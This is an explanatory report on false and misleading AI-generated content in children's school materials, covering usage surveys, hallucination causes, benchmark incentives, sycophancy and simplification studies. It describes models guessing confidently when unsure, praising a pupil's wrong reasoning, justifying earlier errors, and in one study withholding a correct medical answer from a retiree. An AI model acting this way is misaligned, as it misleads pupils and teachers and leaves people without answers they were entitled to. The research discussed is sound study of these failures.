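# False and misleading AI-generated content in children's educational materials

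## What counts as false content and as "information pollution" in school material

AI-generated educational material is text, pictures or exercises that a computer program produces for pupils or for the adults who teach them. Most of the text comes from language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Developers train these models on a large amount of writing. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) lists textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites among the sources. The model learns to predict which piece of text is likely to come next, and it answers a question by making that prediction repeatedly. The resulting text is usually sensible but sometimes false, and a child can't tell that it is false from how fluently it reads.

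Much of this text reaches children through teachers. Education Week (2025), an American newspaper for schools, collected teachers' accounts of their own AI use. A science teacher in New York described using it to make worksheets and questions to go with videos, and a teacher in New Jersey used it to make warm-up exercises and exit tickets, the short checks that end a lesson. In England, the polling firm Teacher Tapp asked between 8,000 and 10,000 teachers about AI in November and December 2025. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports that only 12% had never used it for schoolwork. Of those who had, half made quizzes with it and 45% made test materials, and teachers increasingly reported using it to adapt texts for different reading ages. Most relied on general-purpose chatbots, although companies now sell tools built for schools. These figures measure how many teachers have used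 AI for a task, not the share of worksheets that AI wrote. Only 14% had used it, wholly or partly, to plan their most recent lesson.

American figures are similar. Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*, written for the polling company Gallup, reports that in the 2024–25 school year a third of teachers made worksheets or activities with AI at least monthly, and six in ten used AI for some part of their work. Growth seems to have stopped for now. Gallup's next figure for overall use was 59% (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*), and an Education Week survey found the same levelling-off (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

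Children also use AI programs directly. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among the 9- to 12-year-olds, 81% had used AI, and 74% of those users had used it for schoolwork, or about six in ten of the age group. Across all ages, the most common form was the AI-written summary at the top of a search page, which 75% had used and which can appear without a child asking for it. Figures from Britain and Ireland are lower. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the British regulator Ofcom, reports that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI. In Ireland, the charity CyberSafeKids found that 18% of 8- to 12-year-olds used it for schoolwork and homework, twice the share of a year before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Children's use of AI has 'exploded' in last 12 months,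 experts warn*. Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap, since Common Sense Media told children that search summaries count as AI and asked whether they had ever used AI.

### Kinds of error

Delikoura and colleagues warn that students may rely on output that is incorrect, fabricated or outdated. They divide a model's false statements into four technical types, partly by cause: gaps in what the model has learned, misinterpreted requests, facts wrongly merged, and direct contradictions of established fact. This scheme suits engineers, but a teacher checking a worksheet can more practically sort errors by what is on the page, because the teacher cannot see inside the model and one wrong sentence might belong to several of the four types.

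An invented fact describes something that doesn't exist. For example, a reading passage about the Great Fire of London might quote the diary of a baker's apprentice when no such diary exists. *GenAI and misinformation in education* (Fulsher, Pagkratidou and Kendeou, 2025) mentions a similar problem that teachers now face, in which science projects rely on made-up research citations. A wrong fact is a false claim about something real. An answer key might list the whale as a fish, or a short biography might credit Edison with the telephone, merging two true stories.

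An outdated fact was once correct. A quiz that named Jupiter as the planet with the most moons was right in March 2023 but wrong by the end of May, because astronomers had added dozens of moons to Saturn's count.

False content also includes correct answers with wrong explanations. A tutoring program might tell a pupil that 16/64 equals 1/4 because one can cross out the two sixes. A pupil who then crosses out the threes in 13/39 will get 1/9 instead of 1/3.

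Finally, a text can mislead even if every statement in it is true. A passage might say that Captain Scott led a party to the South Pole, reached it in January 1912 and died on the way back. If it leaves out Amundsen, who had arrived five weeks earlier, most children will conclude that Scott was the first man there. Syed Ibrahim's *A Brief Overview of 'Fake News' in the Age of Information* lists the selective use of information and genuine information taken out of context alongside fabrication.

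Omission is the hardest of these to define, since everything written for a seven-year-old leaves things out. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, points out that AI systems can mislead by simplifying even where scientists agree, and asks when such simplification helps and when it distorts. "Solids keep their shape" is a fair sentence for a first lesson, even though sand is a solid and pours. One workable test is whether the child comes away with a false belief that one more clause would have prevented. The Scott passage fails this test, but the sentence about solids is arguable, because a child may well decide that sand is a liquid.

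An error rate depends a good deal on which errors the researcher looks for. Someone who marks only final answers will accept the crossed-out sixes, and someone who checks each sentence separately will accept the account of Scott.

### Misinformation, disinformation and hallucination

Researchers use the word "misinformation" in a narrow sense, which depends on motive, and in a wide sense. Landoni, Murgia and colleagues use the narrow sense in a footnote to *How does Information Pollution Challenge Children's Right to Information Access?* (2023). They define misinformation as false or misleading information without bad intention, and disinformation as false information spread deliberately to deceive. In the wide sense, misinformation is anything that contradicts the best available evidence, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. Shao uses the wide sense, as do Fulsher and colleagues, who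 add the words "at the time". By their definition, the Jupiter quiz became misinformation in May 2023, although its text had not changed. The wide sense suits school material better because pupils receive the same false sentence whether it began as a model's mistake or as a deliberate hoax that the model picked up, and a teacher may pass on either in good faith.

Fulsher and colleagues also count misconceptions, the mistaken beliefs that pupils already hold, as misinformation. That definition is too broad for tracing an error, because a false sentence on a page and a false belief in a child are separate, and the first does not always cause the second. Their review suggests that there was little research on false content itself. Their search in November 2024 found 20 studies of generative AI and misinformation in school and university education. Sixteen concerned individual learners, and only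 five of those looked at AI producing or repeating misinformation. The other eleven used AI to identify pupils' misconceptions or to prepare learners against false claims in advance.

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis in any source. Hallucination overlaps with misinformation, but a model may make up a date that happens to be right, and this misinforms nobody. Text can also misinform when it contains no hallucinations, as the Scott passage does.

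Shao sets hallucination apart because no one intends it. In the opening example, from February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, though Google had no wish to mislead anyone. Shao infers that the usual remedies, such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy, often assume a communicator with intentions and so fall short. This seems overstated for a worksheet, since a reader can check the claim that a whale is a fish in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. The missing intention matters more for another habit that schools teach, asking who made a text and what they want the reader to believe. That question is useful for judging a sweet manufacturer's web page but yields very little with a hallucination.

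### From polluted web to polluted search

"Information pollution" is a looser term. Meel and Vishwakarma (2020), in *Fake news, rumor, information pollution in social media and web*, defined it as "how the contents on the web are being contaminated intentionally or sometimes unintentionally". They were referring to false information, such as fake news, fake reviews, hoaxes and satire. Other writers broaden the term to suit their subject. Raghavendra (2025), writing about India and the Global South, includes hate speech and malinformation, which is genuine information shared to do harm.

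Landoni, Murgia, Huibers and Pera broadened the definition of "information pollution" to suit children. Their conceptual paper, for a workshop on misinformation and search in Dublin in April 2023, presents an argument and surveys earlier work but reports no new experiment. It deals with search engines, not language models. Their definition covers false information, but also text that children cannot easily understand, material that evokes hate or violence, and material that serves cyberbullying. It also includes a list from Kurt and Emiroğlu (2018), in *Analysis of Students’ Online Information Searching Strategies, Exposure to Internet Information Pollution*, which covers "unnecessary, incorrect, out-of-date, unreliable, inconsistent, commercial information". That study is a slightly odd source for a definition meant for children, since it surveyed 198 students of computer engineering and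 computer education.

Still, some children seem to make a similar division. In a drawing exercise from the group's earlier research, primary pupils pictured good and bad search results as an angel and an evil figure, or as a light bulb switched on and off. One proposed an upward arrow to separate results for children from results for adults.

The paper's three illustrations are Google result pages from March 2023. For a child looking up the physical geography of Italy, one of the top two results misses the point of the question and is hard to read, and the other is for researchers or expert readers. A child who asks how long to wait before swimming after a meal first sees an imprecise answer, in larger type than anything else on the page. The answers below it vary widely because digestion depends on factors such as how much one has eaten and how warm the water is, which a child may not consider.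 A child searching for the solar system sees advertisements first, although pictures of the planets would be more useful. Only the swimming example comes close to false content, and its stated fault is imprecision.

The wide definition covers problems that a study counting only false statements would miss, such as an accurate page that leaves a nine-year-old's question unanswered because the child cannot read it. Landoni and colleagues start from children's right to information, and on that basis both specialist prose and false sentences deny it. They also want the definition to vary with the child's age and purpose, since a page that gets in the way of homework may be fine for leisure reading.

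Under this definition, pollution depends on the reader. An expert page on Italy pollutes a child's search but is useful to a geographer, whereas the claim that a whale is a fish is false for both. The remedies also differ, since a filter that removes advertisements or violent pictures won't catch a false date. Nor does the definition help in judging text simplified by a language model, which teachers now request. Suppose a model turns the expert page on Italy into five short sentences, one of them false. The text now has less pollution of one kind because it is readable, but more of another because it contains an error, and the definition doesn't settle whether the child is better off. Kurt and Emiroğlu's list also includes information that experts did not publish. Read literally, this means that even an error-free ChatGPT worksheet would count as pollution.

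The subject from here on is therefore false content, a term that also covers true statements that mislead by what they omit. Reading level matters mainly because simplifying a text can change whether it is true.

The word "pollution" is also ambiguous. It can mean exposure, the bad material a child meets in a search or lesson, or contamination, the gradual spoiling of sources that everybody uses. Meel and Vishwakarma's phrase about the contents of the web is closer to contamination, while Landoni and colleagues moved the term towards exposure by asking what a child sees on a results page. Language models have created a new route for contamination. Shao describes a possible feedback loop in which AI-generated inaccuracies enter the data used to train later models, and connects it with "model collapse", the decline in a model's quality when its training data contains too little fresh human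 writing.

Exposure and contamination need different measurements because either can occur with very little of the other. A false message from a tutoring program may mislead one pupil and never appear on the web. A false web page adds to the material that search engines and developers collect, even if no child opens it. A teacher who posts an AI-made worksheet on a sharing site can cause both. If the worksheet says Edison invented the telephone, the teacher can correct the error with the class the next morning, but other teachers may already have downloaded it.

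## How a language model comes to state something false

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a program on a huge collection of text to predict each next word. This base model can continue any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and make fewer false statements. Both stages can cause hallucinations, which are much more likely on some school topics than others. A model that always gets the capital of France right may still give a made-up year for the opening of a village school.

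### Facts that appear only once

The statements in a language model's pretraining text aren't labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model receives only examples of fluent writing and has to approximate the patterns in them. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using millions of labelled photographs but can't learn to determine a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many it is given.

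In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their argument starts from an easier task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them false ones picked at random, and sort the true from the false. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Those above a certain cut-off count as true and the rest as false. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

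error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, compares the probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off with their share of the training text. The factor of two is there because only half of the pile comes from real text. For birthdays, V/E is very small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

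No program can tell whether a birthday is correct if it has never seen that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such birthdays are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet logged is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The base model can only guess at those, and nearly every guess will be wrong, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

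The qualifier "at least about" is needed because the full bound subtracts 2/E, δ and a sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the sampling term is about 0.12, which would cut a guarantee of 20% to about 8%. With a billion, it is only about half a percentage point.

The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, which makes it easier for the model to avoid them, since real text has plenty. Each fact is assumed to be arbitrary, meaning that every candidate answer was equally likely to be right and no other fact gives a clue to it. Each fact is written in one fixed way, and questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. The bound is weak unless the model is also calibrated, so that δ is small. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4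 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its later training and less so afterwards. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly, because people mostly do state the date.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had earlier proved a similar bound for statements without questions or the option to decline. The final version of the newer research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. It cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

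Models rarely get the capital of France wrong, because almost every capital appears many times in the training text. The share of capitals that appear only once is near zero, so the bound does not imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues place obituaries that a newspaper printed once and the notes of town meetings at the other extreme. A local-history worksheet draws on this kind of source. The date of a flood, the name of the first headmistress and the trade of the man who built the chapel may each appear in a single document, or in none that a developer collected. The bound is also an average over all the questions in the training text, popular and obscure. A teacher who asks only about her own village asks only obscure questions, so the error rate on her worksheet could be well above the average.

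Quotations, such as those from the apprentice's invented diary of the Great Fire of London, are risky for a related reason. Models reproduce the style of a seventeenth-century diary well because it follows a pattern, but the exact words a particular person wrote on a particular night can't be inferred from that pattern. A model can therefore produce a sentence with the right spelling and tone that nobody ever wrote. Samuel Pepys burying his Parmesan cheese is a much safer subject because many texts repeat the story.

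Models can still make errors about facts that are mentioned often, because the bound gives only a minimum error rate. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogues, reference lists and their authors' web pages, but models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The problem may be shrinking for well-covered subjects. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT made up only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

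Language models can also miscount letters because they process text in chunks that often contain several letters. DEEPSEEK, for example, might be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in the word, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models from spring 2025 gave answers as high as 7. A model that spelled the word out first got it right. A model needs the same skill to write a spelling sheet that asks six-year-olds to find words with two Es.

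Some falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions and hoaxes, are in the training text, and a base model repeats them. Post-training removes some of these. A familiar pattern can also mislead a model when a question departs from it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. Primary maths has many such small variations on well-known puzzles.

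### The reward for guessing

Post-training could in principle remove most of the remaining errors, because a model can learn to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy?* calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" as long as models work by next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues disagree. They point out that a system built from a calculator and a list of questions with known answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be nearly useless for planning a lesson, so the real dispute is over how much usefulness to give up to avoid hallucinations. A useful model has to give many answers that are likely but not certain to be right, and its developer has to decide how much confidence to require before it answers.

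Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage models to guess when they should leave an answer blank. Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a 25% chance of being right about the year in which a market hall burned down, a guess earns 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 points on average, while a blank earns nothing. Even with a 1% chance of being right, guessing would score higher on average. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the guess with a 25% chance averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points, so the blank is better. With a penalty of L points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 50% for a penalty of 1. Some school examinations have used such penalties to discourage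 guessing.

The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below come from Kalai and colleagues, and the average scores are calculated from those rows.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Average score, errors cost nothing | 0.16 | 0.21 |
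| Average score, errors cost 1 point | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Average score, errors cost 3 points | −0.46 | −2.10 |

o4-mini gave more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess if unsure. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini left just 1.5% of the questions unanswered. Its share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56.

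That result matters for worksheets because many classroom requests resemble the second instruction. "Write ten quiz questions about our town, with answers" gives the model no obvious way to leave an answer blank. A model that would decline to name the town's first mayor in conversation may well supply a name in an answer key. Kalai and colleagues did not test worksheet requests, but the error rate rose from 21% to 77% when only the instructions changed.

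It is harder to say how much the benchmarks are to blame. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may score it below an answer that contains factual errors. This establishes that the benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much that affects any particular model, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can train a model to be cautious even when benchmarks reward guessing.

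Declining to answer when unsure does lower a model's score on ordinary leaderboards, though, because they count only right answers. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5 this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. At least one prominent ranking has begun to reward caution. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 5% of a model's overall score on how rarely it guesses wrongly, though it gives 10% to accuracy on the same questions.

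### When the mistake is in the question

Children also ask questions that contain an error. "Why did the Romans build Stonehenge?" is a false-premise question, since the stones had stood for more than two thousand years before the Romans came to Britain. A good reply corrects the premise. In ordinary writing, however, answers usually accept the premise of the question, because people mostly ask about things that exist or happened. Next-word prediction therefore favours a reply that gives reasons for the Romans to have built Stonehenge over one that corrects the mistake.

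A current model will probably correct a child who is wrong about when Stonehenge was built, because so many texts give its age. For rarer facts, the training data may contain nothing that contradicts the child, as when a pupil asks why the Romans built a bridge in her village that is in fact Georgian. The usual benchmarks do little to discourage a confident reply, since nearly all of their questions have an answer. Kalai and colleagues mention an exception, a test of social bias called BBQ, in which the right response to many questions is that nobody could know.

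Agreeing with a pupil's mistaken belief is a separate problem, because the model may well have the correct fact. It will choose 1/4 if asked directly whether 1/8 or 1/4 is larger. But if a child writes "1/8 is bigger because 8 is bigger than 4, isn't it?", it may praise the reasoning and carry on. Researchers call this sycophancy, and *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes it as output that confirms what users expect. A likely source is the part of post-training in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, since people often prefer to hear that they are right. However, the same kind of training has also reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, as Kalai and colleagues note.

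Children's wording may add to the risk of a false answer. *New sources of inaccuracy?* reports that vague or conflicting requests make hallucination more likely, and a nine-year-old's requests are often vague. Delikoura and colleagues report that third-person prompts tend to produce more accurate output than first-person prompts, and a child would normally state a belief in the first person. They add that researchers have hardly studied such effects in education.

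A more knowledgeable model is not necessarily less sycophantic. SimpleQA and similar tests use neutrally worded questions, so a high score does not show how the model will respond to a pupil who is confidently wrong.

### Explanations that do not fit the answer

A model produces an explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. The explanation is a plausible account of how someone might reach the answer, but it may not match how the model reached it. If the model gives a wrong answer first, it will often go on to justify that answer. Kalai and colleagues list "snowballing", in which a model builds further errors on an early one, among the causes of hallucination that earlier researchers had proposed.

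A model can also give a right answer with a wrong explanation. Kalai and colleagues include an example, apparently by accident, when they quote DeepSeek-R1's working to show that a reasoning model can count letters. The model correctly concludes that "DEEPSEEK" has one D, but it spells the word "D-E-E-P-S-E-K", leaving out an E. Counting the Es in that spelling would give three instead of four.

Benchmarks rarely catch faulty working behind a correct answer. Many mathematics tests compare only the final answer with a key, so a model that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 receives full marks. Kalai and colleagues report that language models used as markers sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Developers who select models by these scores therefore have good evidence about the models' answers but little about their working.

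In school material, the reasoning behind an answer is often what the pupil is supposed to learn. A science answer key might correctly state that Britain has winter when the northern half of the Earth tilts away from the Sun, but then add that winter is cold because the Earth is further from the Sun. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. A teacher who checks only the key's first sentence will miss the error.

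### Error rates in late 2026

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that measures factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores unanswered questions. At first, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

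By September 2026 the top score on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test was 44. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, and the test now has 3,000 questions. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 67 in December, with 79% of its answers right.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, gets 79 of every 100 questions right, and its net score of 67 means that it gets about 12 wrong. That leaves about 9 that it declines or answers only in part. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%, although only about 12% of all its responses are wrong.

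Models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. When the models fail to produce the right answer, GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong one about six times in ten, while Gemini 4 Argon nearly always declines to answer.

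A low rate of guessing does not show that a model has much knowledge. In September Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI had explained that a model that has no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. A teacher choosing a model therefore needs to know both the share of questions it answers correctly and how often it guesses on the rest.

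Developers also publish their own figures, which can look far lower. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, according to archived copies of the page examined in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The same edit lowered the rate for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the fixes gave its best estimate of how the models available to users performed. The 2% is not comparable with Artificial Analysis's 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the two figures are for different models and Artificial Analysis excludes correct answers from its denominator.

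A teacher also can't read these percentages as the share of errors on a worksheet. AA-Omniscience consists of difficult questions from professional fields. A model that misses a fifth of them may make no mistakes on the capitals of Europe, but it could miss far more than a fifth of questions about the history of a single street.

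## How accurate and readable answers written for primary pupils are

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain questions for adults, and a correct answer can be as technical as the subject requires. An answer for an eight-year-old has to be readable as well as true, and making it readable can introduce errors that the model would not have made for an adult.

### How a simplification becomes false

When a user asks for an answer that a child can read, a model writes shorter sentences and uses fewer rare words. It also tends to drop words that limit a claim, such as "most", "usually" and "except". Dropping these words can make a claim false, which shorter sentences and common words seldom do.

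A textbook for older pupils might include the sentence "Magnets attract iron, nickel, cobalt and most kinds of steel, but not other common metals such as copper and aluminium." A model could rewrite it for a six-year-old as "Magnets pull iron. They pull most steel too. They do not pull copper." This version leaves out nickel, cobalt and aluminium, but every sentence is true, and a child who relies on it will sort a steel paper clip and a piece of copper pipe correctly. A model could also write "Magnets pull metal." A child who believes that will wrongly expect a magnet to pick up an aluminium drinks can and a gold ring.

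A simplification can be legitimate without being strictly true. A textbook sentence saying that magnets don't pull aluminium is slightly wrong, because they do, but too weakly for an ordinary classroom magnet to show it. Teachers needn't mind, since the sentence gives the right answer for anything a class is likely to test. "Magnets pull metal" is not a legitimate simplification, because it gives the wrong answer for everyday objects such as aluminium cans and brass keys.

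Reading-level formulas can't detect the difference. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the most common, estimates an American school grade from two averages:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The textbook sentence has 20 words and 33 syllables, so it scores 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 33/20 − 15.59, or about grade 11.7. The true rewrite scores 0.6 and the false one 5.2. The formula suits much longer passages, so the exact grades mean little, but the true rewrite is plainly no harder to read than the false one. "Magnets pull some metals" and "Magnets pull all metals" get identical scores because "some" and "all" have one syllable each.

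### What simple wording leaves out

The most direct test of this effect uses words with more than one meaning. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models to define English words, using a plain question, a request for "simple language", and a request to explain the word "like I am 5 years old". When asked plainly about "bat", GPT-4o mini gave several meanings, including the animal and the sports equipment, but its simplified definition mentioned only the animal.

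A definition counted as complete if it gave every meaning of the word, made clear that the word had other meanings, or asked which meaning the user had in mind. The table gives the share of complete definitions.

| Model | Plain question | "In simple language" | "Like I am 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 84% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 37% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 31% | 5% |
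| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 22% | 1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 69% | 25% | 2% |

The models followed the instruction about style. Their plain definitions scored between grades 9 and 11 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, and their definitions for a five-year-old scored between 4 and 5.5.

These percentages aren't error rates. A parent whose five-year-old asks what a bat is will probably also describe one meaning, and that may be better for the child. A single meaning does harm when it is the wrong one, for example when it describes the animal and the child has just met the word in a story about cricket. GPT-4o mini also did most of the marking. On 450 definitions that a researcher marked by hand, its marks matched the researcher's 93% of the time on whether there was more than one meaning, and 86% of the time on whether the definition acknowledged others.

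The same models supplied the other meanings when the question was plain, so lack of knowledge does not explain the drop. A reminder also brought many of those meanings back. When Ellinger and colleagues added "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning", Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete definitions for a five-year-old rose by 51 percentage points, but GPT-4o mini's score on the plain question fell by 17 points. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 116 pairs of better and worse definitions. On words outside that training, its score rose by 26 points for simple language and 14 points for a five-year-old. Teachers can apply the same idea without training a model, by asking for simple words and adding that the text must keep every "some" and "most".

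A user can also state the reader's age instead of asking for simple language. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) compared answers to the same questions when nothing indicated that a child was asking, when the wording hinted at it, and when an instruction gave the user's age as 7 to 11. Hints helped some models more than others, while stating the age produced suitable answers more reliably. The scores measured safety and fit with a child's development, so they don't show whether the answers became more or less accurate.

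*Who's Asking?* (2025) provides some evidence that personal details can lower accuracy. It tested factual questions with and without a description of the person asking, though none of the people described were children. When a question about Parkinson's disease came with a description of a retiree, the model treated it as a request for medical advice and declined to answer, although it had answered the question correctly on its own. In 2,000 cases where the description changed whether the response was right, the model openly withheld information in 229 and commented that the topic did not suit the person in 565. A model might well also refuse to tell a nine-year-old how a virus kills people, which would leave her without an answer but wouldn't give her a false one. No research so far seems to have directly compared factual accuracy with and without a statement that the user is a child.

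### ChatGPT on Ancient Rome

*ChatGPT in the Classroom* (Murgia, Abbasiantaeb et al., 2023) was the earliest close look at answers for primary pupils, and came a few months after ChatGPT's release. It examined whether ChatGPT could adapt its answers to fourth-graders, described in the paper as 10 to 11 years old. The research team included all four researchers who had applied the term "information pollution" to children's searches.

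Researchers took twelve questions about Ancient Rome from a school research assignment that expert teachers had designed. Six asked for a single fact, such as whether Rome's kings came to power by birth or election. Four were open-ended, such as why the first Romans settled on the hills, and two required pupils to connect several pieces of information. An expert teacher then wrote three more questions about people or events that never existed, including "Who was King Tarquinius the Pisquano?" Native speakers translated all fifteen from Italian into English. In each language, the researchers asked ChatGPT every question twice, once as written and once with "explained to a fourth grader" added, which produced 60 responses.

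The added phrase made responses simpler, as expected. For the twelve real questions in Italian, responses became shorter overall but had more sentences, each with fewer words. Their Flesch Reading Ease, an older score on which higher numbers mean easier text, rose from just under 60 to about 70. In English it rose from about 50 to about 75. These changes were fairly consistent for questions that asked for a single fact but less so for open-ended and multi-step ones.

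The text was still too hard. Murgia and colleagues equate scores in the seventies with the reading ability of seventh-graders, aged 13 to 14, which is three years above the intended readers. They also conclude that ChatGPT was more likely to write simple text in English than in Italian. The reading scores only weakly support this conclusion, because each language has its own version of the formula and the same score may not indicate the same difficulty in both.

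Fifty-five fourth-graders at an Italian primary school then rated how readable the child-friendly Italian responses were, on a five-point scale of faces from very unhappy to very happy. Most responses scored between neutral and happy. The two that pupils found easiest were fairly short, and one told a Roman legend, a kind of text the pupils already knew. The researchers suspect that the children understood the responses but were not completely satisfied with them. However, the pupils only rated how easy the texts felt and took no comprehension test.

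For two of the three invented items, ChatGPT seemed to assume that the user had made a typing error and answered about something else. For the third, the child-friendly answer had ChatGPT saying it did not recognise the event, then discussing one with a similar name. Assuming a typing error is understandable for King Tarquinius, since Roman tradition has two kings of that name. But a pupil who asks about an invented king and receives a fluent paragraph about a real one may conclude that the invented king existed, even if every sentence in the paragraph is true. The phrase about a fourth-grader did not prevent this, as ChatGPT handled the two supposed typing errors the same way without it.

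Murgia and colleagues measured readability but did not check whether the responses to the twelve real questions were correct, so their research can't supply an error rate for ChatGPT on Roman history. One of their measures, entropy, was lower for the real questions than for the invented ones, and they interpret this as a sign that ChatGPT was more certain about real history. However, they calculated entropy from the finished text with a program that measures complexity, so it seems to reflect how varied the wording was rather than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

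The study also collected only one response per question and wording, and the model it tested is now more than three years old. Its design is still useful because few later studies have tried questions about invented people on a model that is supposed to be writing for a child.

### Answers by school grade

A larger study, *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), also found that a model's text often did not suit its intended readers. GPT-4 explained the answers to 400 "why" questions for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Adult raters, who played the part of a teacher and did not know the intended level, chose the level that each explanation suited. They chose the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. They judged most explanations to be at high-school level.

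For comparison, the researchers hand-picked explanations from the web for 40 questions, taking the easiest from the internet forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters placed 79% of these correctly. This is a demanding standard for a model because two researchers searched separately and then agreed on the best text. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and no children took part.

A simple explanation can be true and still leave out the reason for what it describes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a high-school pupil who asks why the sky is blue might prefer "Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules" to an answer about the inverse fourth power of wavelength. The simpler answer leaves out that blue light scatters more than red, which is why the sky isn't white. A version for a seven-year-old could keep that reason by saying "Air bounces blue light around more than red."

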